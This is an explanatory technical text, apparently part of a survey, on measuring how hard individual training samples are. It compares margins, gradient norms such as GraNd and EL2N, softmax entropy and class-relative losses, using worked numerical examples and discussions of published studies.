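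### Does a small margin mean a hard sample?

Samples with small margins are usually considered hard, and there is good evidence that this is true on average. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) classified each sample after every layer of a network by the labels of its 30 nearest training samples, and measured difficulty by the first layer from which this prediction matched the network's final answer. Samples whose predictions settled in early layers had larger margins, both in the output and as a distance in input space, and the network tended to learn them earlier in training. When a network's output margins were deliberately reduced, its predictions settled only in the last layers.

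In *Understanding Difficulty-based Sample Weighting with a Universal Difficulty Measure*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue that the size of a sample's margin is not enough to determine its difficulty. They define difficulty as the expected error on the sample when the model is trained repeatedly on different random training sets. The sample's margin varies between these training runs. Assuming the margins follow a normal distribution, they prove that the expected error rises as the average margin falls and as the variance grows, so a sample with a large average margin can still be hard if its margin varies enough.

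For example, suppose we train one network on each of five training sets. One sample has a logit margin of 1 every time. Another has margins of 5, 4, −1, 5 and −2. The second sample has a larger average margin, 2.2, but two of the five networks misclassify it. With the exponential loss that the paper uses, exp(−margin), its average loss is 2.03, compared with 0.37 for the first.

In their experiment on CIFAR-10, samples with larger average margins usually, but not always, had smaller errors. The objection therefore refines the usual claim without overturning it. The proof also defines the "true margin" as a distance to an ideal boundary but calculates it as the average logit margin. The conclusion is sound for logit margins, but applying it to distances would need a further argument.

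Measuring this variance takes several training runs, more than most users of a margin want to do. *Trajectory-Based Difficulty Scoring for Reliable Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) instead measures how much a prediction fluctuates within one run of gradient boosting, a method that builds a model by adding many small decision trees in sequence. Predictions that swing back and forth as trees are added are associated with small, unstable margins. The swings may come from a shortage of similar samples, which more data would help with, or from overlapping classes, which it would not. The score does not distinguish between these causes.

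## Gradient norm

The gradient norm measures how strongly a sample pushes the network to change, while loss and margin describe the network's output for that sample. A gradient is a list of derivatives, one for each quantity that could change, and its norm is the length of that list treated as a vector. Papers use "gradient norm" for the norm of the derivatives with respect to the logits, the last layer's weights or all the weights, and these three versions can rank the same samples differently.

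### From the loss to the logit gradient

Written in logits, the cross-entropy loss of a sample is

loss = −u_y + ln(exp(u_1) + exp(u_2) + … + exp(u_K))

The logit gradient comes from differentiating the loss, −u_y + log Σ_j exp(u_j), with respect to each logit u_k, where y is the labelled class. The derivative of the first term is −1 if k = y and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the logarithm is exp(u_k) / Σ_j exp(u_j), which is the softmax probability p_k. The derivative of the loss is therefore p_k − t_k, where t is the one-hot label vector, and the full logit gradient is p − t.

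For sample B this is (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) − (1, 0, 0) = (−0.55, 0.50, 0.05). Raising the logit of class 1 by 0.01 would lower the loss by about 0.0055. The entries always add up to zero because p and t each sum to 1. This fits the fact that adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the loss.

| Sample | Logit gradient | Euclidean norm | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−0.10, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.122 | 0.20 |
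| B | (−0.55, 0.50, 0.05) | 0.745 | 1.10 |
| C | (−0.60, 0.30, 0.30) | 0.735 | 1.20 |
| D | (−0.98, 0.97, 0.01) | 1.379 | 1.96 |

The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The L1 norm is the sum of their absolute values. It always equals 2(1 − p_y), because the labelled class contributes 1 − p_y and the probabilities of the other classes also add up to 1 − p_y. At any one moment, the L1 norm therefore ranks samples in the same order as the loss, with C harder than B.

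The Euclidean norm reverses the order of B and C, as the margins do, because squaring gives more weight to one large entry than to several small ones. B's error falls almost entirely on one rival class, while C's is split between two. The norms differ only slightly, at 0.745 for B and 0.735 for C.

Unlike the loss, the Euclidean norm has an upper limit, √2 (about 1.414), which it approaches when the network puts nearly all its probability on one wrong class. If D's p_y fell from 0.02 to 0.0001, its loss would more than double, from 3.91 to 9.21, but its norm would rise by about 3%. In a batch of these four samples, D contributes 68% of the total loss but 46% of the total norm.

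### From the last layer to the whole network

Training changes weights, not logits. The weight vector W_j of class j affects only the logit u_j, and it does so through the feature vector h, so the gradient of the loss with respect to W_j is (p_j − t_j) · h. Squaring and adding over all the classes gives

last-layer gradient norm = ‖p − t‖ · ‖h‖

The length of the feature vector can change the ranking. If B's feature vector has length 2 and C's has length 3, their last-layer gradient norms are 1.49 and 2.20, so C ranks as harder even though B has the larger logit gradient. The feature length and the logit gradient both come from the forward pass, the step that turns an input into logits, so this norm takes almost no extra computation.

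The earlier layers are more expensive. Let ψ_k be the gradient of logit k with respect to all the weights in the network. By the chain rule, the sample's full gradient is

(p_1 − t_1) ψ_1 + (p_2 − t_2) ψ_2 + … + (p_K − t_K) ψ_K

Computing a sample's gradient norm takes a backward pass, which works from the last layer back to the first. Ordinary training runs one backward pass for a whole batch and obtains only the combined gradient. The individual norms can't be recovered from that gradient because, for example, two gradients of length 5 that point in opposite directions add up to zero. The simplest way to get the norms is to run a separate backward pass for each sample.

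### GraNd and EL2N

Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, turned the full gradient norm and the logit gradient norm into difficulty scores. Both are averages over training runs, taken at a chosen epoch:

GraNd = average of ‖gradient of the loss with respect to all weights‖

EL2N = average of ‖p − t‖

GraNd stands for "gradient normed" and EL2N for "error L2-norm". The scores are averaged over several training runs because a sample's gradient depends on the random initial weights and the order of the batches. Paul and colleagues averaged over ten runs. They found that scores from a single network were less useful for choosing training samples, and that going beyond 10 to 20 runs added little. The runs can stop early, and ten runs of 20 epochs take as many training steps as one ordinary run of 200 epochs.

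The scoring itself takes far less computation with EL2N than with GraNd. Over ten runs on CIFAR-10, GraNd requires 500,000 separate gradients, each with about 11 million entries for ResNet-18, one of the networks in the paper. EL2N needs only ten probabilities per image from each run.

Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, defines EL2N with the squared norm instead of the norm. Squaring doesn't change how samples rank within one run, but it can change how they rank when scores are averaged across runs. For example, if one sample has norms of 0.7 and 0.7 in two runs and another has 0.1 and 1.2, the first has the higher average norm (0.70 against 0.65), but the second has the higher average squared norm (0.73 against 0.49).

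### What a small gradient guarantees

The case for GraNd rests on a lemma about a single training step. Let g_j be the gradient of training sample j and g* the gradient of any other sample, which we'll call the target. A step with learning rate η moves the weights by −η times the sum of the training gradients. To a first approximation, the target's loss therefore falls by

η (g* · g_1 + g* · g_2 + …)

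Removing sample j from training removes the term η g* · g_j. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so the removal changes the fall in the target's loss by at most

η ‖g*‖ · ‖g_j‖

The factor η‖g*‖ is the same whichever training sample we remove. Ranking samples by ‖g_j‖ therefore ranks them by the greatest effect each could have on the target, and the ranking is the same for every target. If a sample's gradient is small, leaving it out of this step can have little effect on anything else the network is learning.

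A sample with a large gradient can still have a small effect, because the effect also depends on the angle between its gradient and the target's. Suppose η = 0.1 and ‖g*‖ = 2. A sample with norm 5 has a bound of 1.0, but if the cosine between the two gradients is 0.02, its effect is only 0.02. A sample with norm 1 and a cosine of 0.5 has a bound of 0.2 and an effect of 0.1, five times the first sample's effect. Paul and colleagues note that large gradients may cancel each other out, which makes the bound loose.

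The bound also doesn't depend on the sign of the effect. A sample that raises the target's loss can score as high as one that lowers it, so a high GraNd score doesn't mean that a sample is useful. The lemma covers only one step, and the vectors ψ_k change as the weights change. Paul and colleagues extend the argument to a whole run only for a single-output network with fixed ψ. In that case, a sample that the network learns quickly has a lower score on average.

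### When EL2N approximates GraNd

EL2N leaves out the vectors ψ_k. For it to approximate GraNd, they must be roughly orthogonal (at right angles) to one another, and roughly equal in length across both classes and samples. If every ψ_k has length s, the cross terms vanish and the squared norm of the full gradient becomes

s² ((p_1 − t_1)² + … + (p_K − t_K)²) = s² ‖p − t‖²

GraNd is then s times EL2N, and the two rank samples identically.

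In the last layer, the first condition holds exactly because each logit has its own weights. The lengths all equal ‖h‖, so only differences in feature length between samples can change the ranking. In earlier layers the classes share weights, and the approximation can fail badly. For example, if the network represents classes 1 and 2 so similarly that ψ_1 and ψ_2 are identical, while ψ_3 is orthogonal to them and equally long, B's errors on classes 1 and 2 nearly cancel. Its gradient norm is then 0.07s instead of 0.745s. C's norm is 0.42s, so C now has the larger gradient.

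Real networks seem to be closer to the favourable case. Paul and colleagues cite earlier measurements by Fort and Ganguli, in which the average logit gradients of different classes stayed nearly orthogonal throughout training. Their own experiments suggest that EL2N approximates GraNd accurately after a few epochs. EL2N was also better than GraNd for pruning (dropping samples from the training set), so its usefulness does not come from how well it approximates GraNd.

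### The error about untrained networks

The 2021 version of the paper also reported that GraNd works at initialization, before any training. Networks trained on the samples with the highest scores were significantly more accurate than networks trained on a random selection, which implied that an untrained network could already identify the important samples. This was surprising, partly because an untrained network's weights contain no information about the labels. In theory, the score averaged over enough initializations shouldn't depend on a sample's label.

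Kirsch suspected that GraNd at initialization mostly measured the norm of the input. In a single-layer classifier, the gradient norm is ‖p − t‖ times the input norm, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and t is the one-hot label. An untrained network gives each of K classes a probability of about 1/K, so with ten classes ‖p − t‖ is about 0.95 for every sample, and only the input norm distinguishes them. Deep networks behaved similarly on CIFAR-10, where GraNd at initialization had a strong rank correlation with input norm in three separate implementations.

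Kirsch then repeated the pruning experiment in two of them. Neither GraNd at initialization nor input norm did better than choosing samples at random, while GraNd after some training did about as well as EL2N.

The cause was a bug in Flax, the software library Paul and colleagues used. Their code tried to load the network saved at step 0, but Flax loaded the latest saved network instead, because it used the test "if step" to check whether a step had been specified, and Python treats 0 as false. The scores "at initialization" therefore came from networks that had already been trained. Flax's developers fixed the bug in April 2021, but Paul and colleagues didn't know about it and never reran the experiments.

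The corrected version of "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reports that GraNd scores at initialization don't perform well. It still contains a few outdated passages, including a remark in the discussion that pruning sometimes works "even at initialization". The error doesn't affect the paper's lemma or its EL2N results, and Kirsch reproduced EL2N's performance at epoch 20.

### Single outputs and input pixels

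Two other scores have similar names but measure different things. Li, Liu and Wang (2018), in *Gradient Harmonized Single-stage Detector*, work on object detection, where a network examines a very large number of candidate boxes in an image. Each class has its own yes-or-no output, which a sigmoid function turns into a probability p between 0 and 1. The label p* is 1 if the box contains the class and 0 if it doesn't. The derivative of the loss with respect to the raw output is p − p*, and its size is

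g = |p − p*|

When the predicted car probability is 0.9, g is 0.1 for a box that contains a car and 0.9 for a patch of empty road. Li and colleagues call g the "gradient norm" for convenience, but note that the strict definition covers all the weights. In a two-class softmax classifier, the Euclidean norm of the logit gradient is √2 times 1 − p_y, so it would rank samples in the same order as g.

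In a fully trained detector, most boxes had g close to 0, but boxes with g near 1 were slightly more common than boxes with intermediate values. Li and colleagues treat the boxes near 1 as outliers. Their gradient harmonizing mechanism gives less weight to samples with common values of g.

Variance of gradients (VoG) is less closely related to the gradient norm. In *Estimating Example Difficulty using Variance of Gradients*, Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker (2020) take the derivative of one class's logit with respect to each input pixel. They do this at several checkpoints (copies of the network saved during training), measure how much each pixel's derivative varies between checkpoints, and average over the pixels. They then subtract the average score for the sample's class and divide by that class's standard deviation.

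VoG therefore uses neither gradients of the loss nor gradients with respect to the weights, and a photograph whose pixel gradients are large but don't change during training has a variance of zero. VoG can also be computed without a label, by using the predicted class instead. Seedat and colleagues' catalogue of hardness scores groups GraNd with VoG as gradient-based methods and lists EL2N separately, although GraNd's formula is much closer to EL2N's than to VoG's.

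The meaning of a high VoG depends on which stage of training the checkpoints come from. Agarwal and colleagues computed VoG from the first three epochs and from the last three, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Test samples with high VoG had the highest error rates when the checkpoints were late, but lower error rates when they were early. They attribute this to easy samples dominating the updates early in training and hard samples dominating later. This explanation is plausible but indirect, since VoG is computed from pixel gradients, which training doesn't use to update the model. Late checkpoints are therefore the better choice for finding hard samples with VoG.

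### Per-sample gradients in language models

For large language models, the main obstacle is memory. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, calculated that storing the full gradients of 32 samples for a model with 8 billion weights takes about 512 GB. They instead used LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small added matrices, whose gradients took about 10 GB.

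Other work computes gradients for fewer samples or fewer parameters. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that discards documents with very low or very high perplexity before the backward pass, then computes one LoRA gradient for each remaining document. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) computes per-sample gradients for the last layer only.

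Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *LESSER*, avoid the backward pass by using the last-layer formula. For a text, the gradient is the sum over tokens of (p − t) times the feature vector at that position, and the forward pass supplies both. For a pool of 197,196 fine-tuning samples, they estimate that this takes 3.2 hours on one GPU, compared with 56.2 hours for LESS, an established method that uses LoRA gradients from four checkpoints. The last-layer method was still 4.4 times as fast as LESS with a single checkpoint.

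The last-layer gradient may be good enough for choosing a training set, but it is a weak basis for judging a single sample. Zhang and colleagues rank samples by how well their gradients align with those of a few examples from the target task. Rankings from last-layer and full-network gradients had a median rank correlation of 0.52, and the two methods selected almost entirely different samples. Models fine-tuned on the two selections still scored within 1.3 points of each other on average, and the selected batches pushed the model in partly similar directions.

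#### Norms without gradients

A sample's gradient norm can be computed without building the gradient itself. The technique, called "ghost clipping", comes from differentially private training, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person's data. This training scales down every sample's gradient whose norm exceeds a threshold, so it needs a norm for each sample at every step. Ghost clipping computes the norms from quantities that the forward and backward passes already produce (*Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings*, 2026).

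For one token, the gradient of a layer's weights is the outer product of the layer's input vector a and the loss gradient at its output, g, so its norm is ‖a‖ · ‖g‖, as in the last-layer formula. For a text of T tokens, the squared norm is the sum of (a_s · a_r)(g_s · g_r) over all pairs of tokens s and r. If the layers have separate weights, the squared norm of the full gradient is the sum of the layers' squared norms. If two layers share one matrix, their gradient contributions add before we take the norm. For example, contributions of norm 3 and 4 in the same direction give a norm of 7, whereas adding their squared norms would give a norm of 5.

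Ghost clipping needs much more memory for long texts because the number of token pairs grows with the square of the text's length. By the formulas in *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (Ullah, Aketi and colleagues, 2026), storing one sample's gradient for a layer with 4,096 × 4,096 weights takes about 17 million numbers. Ghost clipping needs 2 million for a text of 1,000 tokens but 200 million for one of 10,000. The paper's alternative estimates the norm from 32 random projections and needs about 450,000 numbers for the longer text. In tests on a model with about a billion weights, it kept the same performance with up to 40% less memory. Because the norms are estimates, two samples with similar norms may be ranked in the wrong order.

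Some uses of the gradient norm don't need a value for each sample. *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how noisy a batch's gradient is without computing per-sample norms, because these require custom GPU code. It compares the squared norm of the gradient on each GPU with that of the average over all GPUs, which training computes anyway. The difference is enough to calculate the total variance between samples, but not each sample's contribution.

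#### Length and direction

A language model's gradient norm also depends on the length of the text. Suppose each token's gradient has norm 1 and the directions are unrelated. The sum over 100 tokens then has a norm of about 10, and the average has a norm of about 0.1. The norm therefore rises with text length if the loss is summed over tokens and falls if it is averaged. The survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) reports an analysis in which the norm falls as the sequence gets longer. *Learn More, Forget Less* (2025) averages the gradients over tokens to remove the effect of length, but averaging can replace a bias towards long texts with one towards short texts, as in the example above.

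Partly for this reason, methods such as LESS compare only the directions of gradients. Je and Raffel tested whether the size or direction of gradients better predicts how much fine-tuning data a task needs. For each of 30 tasks, they took the median gradient norm of 32 samples. Its rank correlation with the task's data efficiency (how quickly performance improved as they added data) was only 0.16. The median cosine between pairs of gradients, computed on 32 samples on which the model had low confidence, had a rank correlation of 0.63. Their comparison is between tasks, so it doesn't show that the norm fails to rank the samples within one task. It fits the lemma, in which the norm only limits a sample's effect and the angle determines how much of that limit the sample reaches.

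## Softmax entropy

The loss, the margins and the gradient norms all require the sample's label. Softmax entropy requires only the softmax output. It measures how evenly the output spreads its probability over the classes:

entropy = −(p_1 log2 p_1 + p_2 log2 p_2 + … + p_K log2 p_K)

Softmax entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2, as in Zhou and colleagues' list of training characteristics. It is 0 when one class has all the probability, and its maximum is log2 K, when each of the K classes has probability 1/K. That maximum is 1.585 bits for three classes, 3.32 for ten and 9.97 for 1,000, so an entropy of 1.5 bits is very high for a three-class network and fairly low for an ImageNet classifier. Dividing the entropy by log2 K puts it on a scale from 0 to 1 for any number of classes.

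The entropies of the four samples are 0.569 bits for A, 1.234 for B, 1.571 for C and 0.222 for D. Entropy ranks them D, A, B, C from easiest to hardest.

Suppose a person checks D and changes its label from class 1 to class 2. Its loss falls from 3.912 to 0.030, its softmax margin rises from −0.95 to 0.95, and the norm of its logit gradient drops from 1.379 to 0.037, but its entropy stays at 0.222. A label can affect entropy only indirectly, by changing the weights during training. A network that has memorised a wrong label usually gives that sample a confident, low-entropy output.

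### Entropy as an expected loss

Take a softmax output p and draw a label at random from it. Class j comes up with probability p_j and produces a loss of −ln p_j, so the average loss over many draws is

−(p_1 ln p_1 + p_2 ln p_2 + … + p_K ln p_K)

This is the entropy again, with natural logarithms. For sample A, nine draws in ten give a loss of 0.105 and the tenth gives 2.996, which averages to 0.394. Entropy is therefore the loss we should expect if the probabilities were exactly right. Because the two quantities are in the same units, we can subtract one from the other:

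| Sample | Loss | Entropy (natural log) | Loss minus entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.105 | 0.394 | −0.289 |
| B | 0.799 | 0.856 | −0.057 |
| C | 0.916 | 1.089 | −0.173 |
| D | 3.912 | 0.154 | 3.758 |

The difference between loss and entropy shows how surprising the label is, given the output. B is misclassified, but the model gave its label a probability of 0.45, so its loss is close to its entropy. D's loss is 25 times its entropy.

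Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, treat entropy as the baseline for predicting a model's loss without seeing the label. For two-class problems, they prove that a method that sees only the model's output can beat entropy only if the model is miscalibrated, meaning that its probabilities don't match how often the classes occur. If a model is calibrated, 80% of the samples to which it gives a 0.8 probability of class 1 belong to class 1. A method that also sees the input can beat entropy only if the model is miscalibrated on some identifiable group of inputs. In their experiments, trained loss predictors had a larger advantage over entropy when the base model's calibration errors within groups were larger.

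Entropy can also predict the loss exactly when a model cannot distinguish the classes. If a two-class model assigns each class a probability of 0.5 for every input, its loss and entropy are both 0.693 in natural logarithms, whatever the labels are.

### Confident errors

Entropy ranks D as the easiest of the four samples, while the loss, both margins and the norm of the logit gradient rank it hardest. In *Difficulty Estimation in Natural Language Tasks with Action Scores*, Angelov, Tashu and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) found many samples like D in real text data. They compared entropy with the action score, another name for the cumulative loss, which they computed on validation samples that the network doesn't train on.

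In the first task, a BERT language model learned to label short texts with one of six emotions. One text, about someone overshadowed by supporting characters, was labeled "love", but the network predicted "sadness". Its action score over six epochs was 33.06, an average loss of 5.5 per epoch, which corresponds to a p_y of about 0.004, but its entropy was only 0.01. On MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs similar to SNLI, the samples with the highest action score (43.99) and the lowest (0.017) both had an entropy of 0.0025.

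The comparison is slightly uneven because the entropy comes from the last epoch and the action score from all six. This probably matters little here, because the loss on the cluster of difficult emotion texts rose from epoch to epoch, so the last epoch's loss alone would have flagged them. Some of these texts may also have wrong or debatable labels, in which case the low entropy is reasonable for the text and the high loss is due to the label.

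The two scores agreed much better on summaries of chat conversations, where the relationship was nearly linear. The three hardest conversations had entropies between 1.2 and 1.9, and the three easiest between 0.27 and 0.40. One likely reason is that both scores are averages over all the tokens of a summary, so a single surprising token influences them less than a single surprising label does in classification.

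### Logit scale and calibration

Entropy depends on the scale of the logits. If we double the logits of the four samples, every predicted class stays the same, but A's entropy falls from 0.569 to 0.060 bits, B's from 1.234 to 1.036 and C's from 1.571 to 1.527. A rule that flags samples above 0.5 bits would flag A, B and C before the doubling but only B and C after it.

Researchers usually describe the scale of the logits by a temperature T, which divides them all. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) proves that entropy always rises with temperature, unless all the logits are equal. Modern networks tend to be overconfident. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) links this to low-entropy outputs and corrects it with temperature scaling, which chooses the single T that minimises the average loss on held-out labelled samples.

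Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling makes entropy a correct estimate of the loss on average over the held-out samples. The derivative of the average loss with respect to 1/T equals T times the difference between the average loss and the average entropy. At the temperature that minimizes this loss, the derivative is zero, so the two averages are equal.

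Temperature scaling doesn't make entropy correct for each sample. The average loss of A to D is 1.433, and their average entropy is 0.623 nats. A temperature of about 4.2 makes the two averages equal. D's entropy then rises to 1.41 bits, but it is still the lowest of the four, because one temperature for all samples can't single out D's confident but wrong prediction.

Changing the temperature can also reorder samples. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with the four-class outputs (0.45, 0.40, 0.10, 0.05) and (0.20, 0.20, 0.40, 0.20). The first has the higher top probability, but at a temperature of 0.3 the second does, by 0.771 to 0.594. The order of their entropies also reverses, but only at a lower temperature. The entropies are originally 1.60 and 1.92 bits, and become 0.94 and 0.56 bits at a temperature of 0.2.

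Two networks trained on slightly different data can differ in scale in the same way, so an entropy threshold chosen for one may not suit the other. Han, Kim and colleagues (2025) had this problem in *FOSSIL*, where they built a curriculum for diagnosing mpox from photographs of skin and wanted to sort 102 mpox photographs by entropy into four stages, from easy to very hard. Across five folds (different splits into training and validation data), the median entropy ranged from 0.821 to 0.910. A cut-off at 0.871, the median in one fold, would put more than half of the photographs above it in the fold with the highest median and fewer than half in the fold with the lowest.

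Han and colleagues therefore replaced entropy with 1 minus the largest probability, which also needs no label. Their evidence that entropy thresholds shift is sound, but their case for the replacement is weaker. The largest probability also depends on the scale of the logits, and they report no fold-by-fold figures for the new score. Its published values also don't fit its formula. The score reaches 0.944 on the mpox photographs, which means a top probability of 0.056. An output with a top probability that low has an entropy of at least 2.9, even in natural logarithms, but none of the reported entropies is above 1.25, so the two scores can't both come from the same outputs.

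The final version of their method also recalculated the cut-offs within each fold, as quartiles of the scores. This solves the problem of shifting cut-offs for any score, including entropy.

### Selecting from data that already has labels

A score that ignores a dataset's labels discards useful information. Paul and colleagues tested this in an appendix to their work on GraNd and EL2N, using three scores that don't need labels: the norm of the sum of the logit gradients ψ_k (the gradients of each logit with respect to the weights), the sum of the squared norms of the ψ_k, and the distance between the softmax output and a uniform distribution, ‖p − 1/K‖. They computed each score over ten networks, both before training and at epoch 20, then trained three new networks on the half of CIFAR-10 with the highest scores. None of the label-free scores did significantly better than a random half, while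 EL2N at epoch 20 did.

This is good evidence that EL2N's usefulness depends on the label, but it doesn't settle whether entropy is useful. The distance from an even distribution is largest for the most confident outputs. For A to D it is 0.69, 0.35, 0.08 and 0.78, the reverse of their order by entropy. Paul and colleagues therefore kept roughly the low-entropy half of the samples, which a method that favours hard samples would drop.

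*Coreset Selection via LLM-based Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) reports that selection by entropy itself also performs poorly. With half of CIFAR-10 removed, it led to an accuracy of 92.1%, against 93.4% for random selection. With 90% removed, accuracy was 66.5% for entropy and about 79% for random selection.

Scores that use labels do better than entropy at moderate pruning rates and much worse at high ones. In *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022), AUM and the forgetting score (how often a sample goes from right to wrong during training) beat random selection as long as less than 70% of CIFAR-10 was removed. At 90%, they reached only 28.06% and 34.03% accuracy. Zheng and colleagues attribute the drop to poor coverage, since a set of only hard samples leaves out the common, easy ones that make up most of the data. Entropy has the same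 problem in a milder form, but it doesn't beat random selection at moderate pruning rates.

When the training set had no labels, the concept-bottleneck method used the predictions of CLIP, a pretrained model of images and text, as labels. Its selections then outperformed random ones at every pruning rate.

### Choosing samples to label

*A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025) points out that most methods for selecting training data need labels, because they use losses, margins or gradients, or keep a set number of samples per class. Entropy needs no labels, which is a clear advantage when the data is unlabelled. In pool-based active learning, a network trains on a small labelled set and then scores a large unlabelled pool. People label the highest-scoring samples, the network trains again on the enlarged set, and the cycle repeats until the labelling budget runs out.

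Two other common scores also need no labels. Least-confidence sampling picks the sample whose largest probability is lowest, and margin sampling picks the one with the smallest gap between its two largest probabilities. If A to D had no labels, entropy and least confidence would both pick C first, and margin sampling would pick B, where the gap is only 0.05. All three would leave D until last, although labeling it would show that the model's error on it is the worst of the four.

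These scores can also be misleading when a model is poorly calibrated. In *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*, Bui, Maifeld-Carucci and Liu (2025) multiplied the logits of each MNIST sample by a random factor, which preserves the predictions but changes how the samples rank by confidence. Over 50 rounds of ten labels each, least-confidence sampling with these altered values reached a lower accuracy than their method, which first picks the samples with the highest estimated calibration error. They attribute the result to least-confidence sampling choosing uninformative samples.

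Results for entropy in active learning are mixed. In one of the better results, from *Deep Active Learning for Lung Disease Severity Classification from Chest X-rays* (2025), entropy sampling had an error rate of 0.06 on a two-class task, against 0.11 for random sampling with the same amount of data. It also picked more samples from the rarer class, so some of the gain may come from better class balance. In *Gradient-Discrepancy Acquisition for Pool-Based Active Learning* (2026), entropy often gave fast early gains on one tabular dataset but was among the weaker methods, together with random selection, on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of forum posts.

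*An Active Learning Framework for Data-Efficient, Human-in-the-Loop Enzyme Function Prediction* (2026) found that entropy and the other selection strategies matched standard training in predicting enzyme function while processing much less data. Since the comparison is with standard training, it doesn't show whether a random selection of the same size would have done as well.

*probly* (2026), a software library for measuring uncertainty, includes a broader comparison. On tabular data, no method beat an ordinary model with margin sampling, and most didn't even beat that model with random sampling. Among the methods tested, those that only recalibrate the probabilities did best, perhaps because they steer selection towards decision boundaries, where the labels are noisy. On CIFAR-10, ensembles were clearly better, but mainly because they predict better. Even with random sampling, they matched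 a single network with margin sampling.

Small gains over random selection need careful interpretation. The review *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) notes that the reported performance of random sampling varies by up to 13% between studies with the same dataset and settings, and recommends repeated random baselines. In the chest X-ray study, the random baseline's error was 0.11 ± 0.05, a spread as large as the gain from entropy.

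## Loss and margin relative to a class average or a reference model

A loss of 0.916 is high in a class that the network has nearly learned and low in one that it often gets wrong. Relative scores allow for this by subtracting a baseline. Zhou and colleagues, whose list of ten training characteristics includes two such scores, use the average over the sample's class:

relative loss = loss − average loss of class y

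relative margin = softmax margin − average softmax margin of class y

Sample C has a loss of 0.916. Its relative loss is +0.716 in a class with an average loss of 0.20, and −0.584 in a class with an average loss of 1.50. A positive relative loss or a negative relative margin marks a sample as harder than its class average. If the two classes have average margins of 0.80 and −0.10, C's margin of 0.10 gives relative margins of −0.70 and +0.20.

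Relative loss is the log of the ratio of the class's typical p_y (a geometric mean) to the sample's p_y. A class with an average loss of 0.20 has a typical p_y of exp(−0.20), or 0.819. C's p_y is 0.40, about half of that, so its relative loss is ln(0.819 / 0.40), or 0.716.

Subtracting the class average loss lowers every loss in a class by the same amount, so it changes how samples compare between classes but not their order within a class. By plain loss, C is harder than B (0.916 against 0.799). If B were in a class with an average loss of 0.20 and C in one with an average of 1.50, B would be harder by relative loss (+0.599 against −0.584). But the subtraction ignores how widely losses vary within a class. A relative loss of +0.716 is extreme if the class's losses have a standard deviation of 0.1 and ordinary if it is 1.5. The variance of gradients score corrects for this by also dividing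 by the class's standard deviation.

### Why compare losses within a class

Label noise is one good reason to compare a sample's loss with its class average. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (Gui, Wang and Tian, 2021) analyses the common rule that samples with small losses probably have correct labels, assuming that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. A network that minimises the expected loss on such data learns the noise rates. If 45% of cats are labelled "dog", the network gives every cat a 0.45 probability of "dog", so a cat labelled "dog" has a loss of 0.799. If only 40% of deer keep their label and the rest are split evenly between two other classes, a correctly labelled deer has a loss of 0.916, which is higher than the mislabelled cat's.

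Gui and colleagues prove that, among samples with the same label, the correctly labelled ones have smaller losses. The proof requires the share of a class that keeps its correct label to be larger than the share mislabelled as any one other class, and larger than the share of any other class that is mislabelled as this one. When they broke this condition on CIFAR-10, some wrongly labelled samples had smaller losses than correctly labelled ones.

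They also selected CIFAR-10 samples by mean loss over training, both across the whole dataset and class by class. With 30% noise between similar classes, such as trucks labelled as automobiles, selecting class by class raised the share of correct labels among the selected samples from 95.37% to 97.97%. With uniform noise the gain was below 0.2 points, as expected when noise affects all classes alike. Their method assumes known noise rates, and class-by-class selection can use a separate rate for each class, so some of the 2.6-point gain may come from knowing these rates.

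### Estimating the class average

The simplest estimate of a class's average loss is the mean of its samples' training losses from the previous epoch. This takes almost no extra computation, but the network has changed since those losses were computed. A running mean is more current, and can be updated each time the class appears in a batch, using the same rule as dynamic instance hardness with γ = 0.1.

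Both are unreliable for small classes. Class sizes in ImageNet-LT range from 5 to 1,280 samples. If losses in a class have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of their average is 0.04 for the largest class and 0.67 for the smallest. A running mean also updates rarely for a small class. If the smallest class's five images fall in five different batches, 59% of the estimate still comes from earlier epochs.

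In a small class, the sample's own loss shifts the average. If four samples average 0.5 and the fifth has a loss of 3.9, the class average is 1.18 and the fifth sample's relative loss is 2.72, although its loss is 3.4 above the average of the other four. In a class with one sample, relative loss is always zero.

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Model Resilience via Implicit Adversarial Data Augmentation*, had the same problem estimating the covariance of each class's feature vectors, because rare classes have too few samples. They estimate the covariance by aggregating over all batches, then correct it on a small, clean and balanced extra dataset. The same correction could work for a class's average loss if such a dataset is available.

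Averages for single classes are noisy even without a long tail. In *CTRL* (2022), a study of label errors, the loss curves of ten CIFAR-100 classes fluctuated much more than the loss averaged over all classes.

Wrong labels raise the class average. Suppose 90 samples in a class have a loss of 0.2 and ten mislabelled ones have a loss of 4.0. The average is 0.58, so a hard but correctly labelled sample with a loss of 1.5 has a relative loss of +0.92 and still stands out. If half the labels are wrong, the average is 2.1 and the same sample has a relative loss of −0.6, so it looks easier than average. A median would stay at 0.2 in the first case, but it would also fail once half the labels are wrong.

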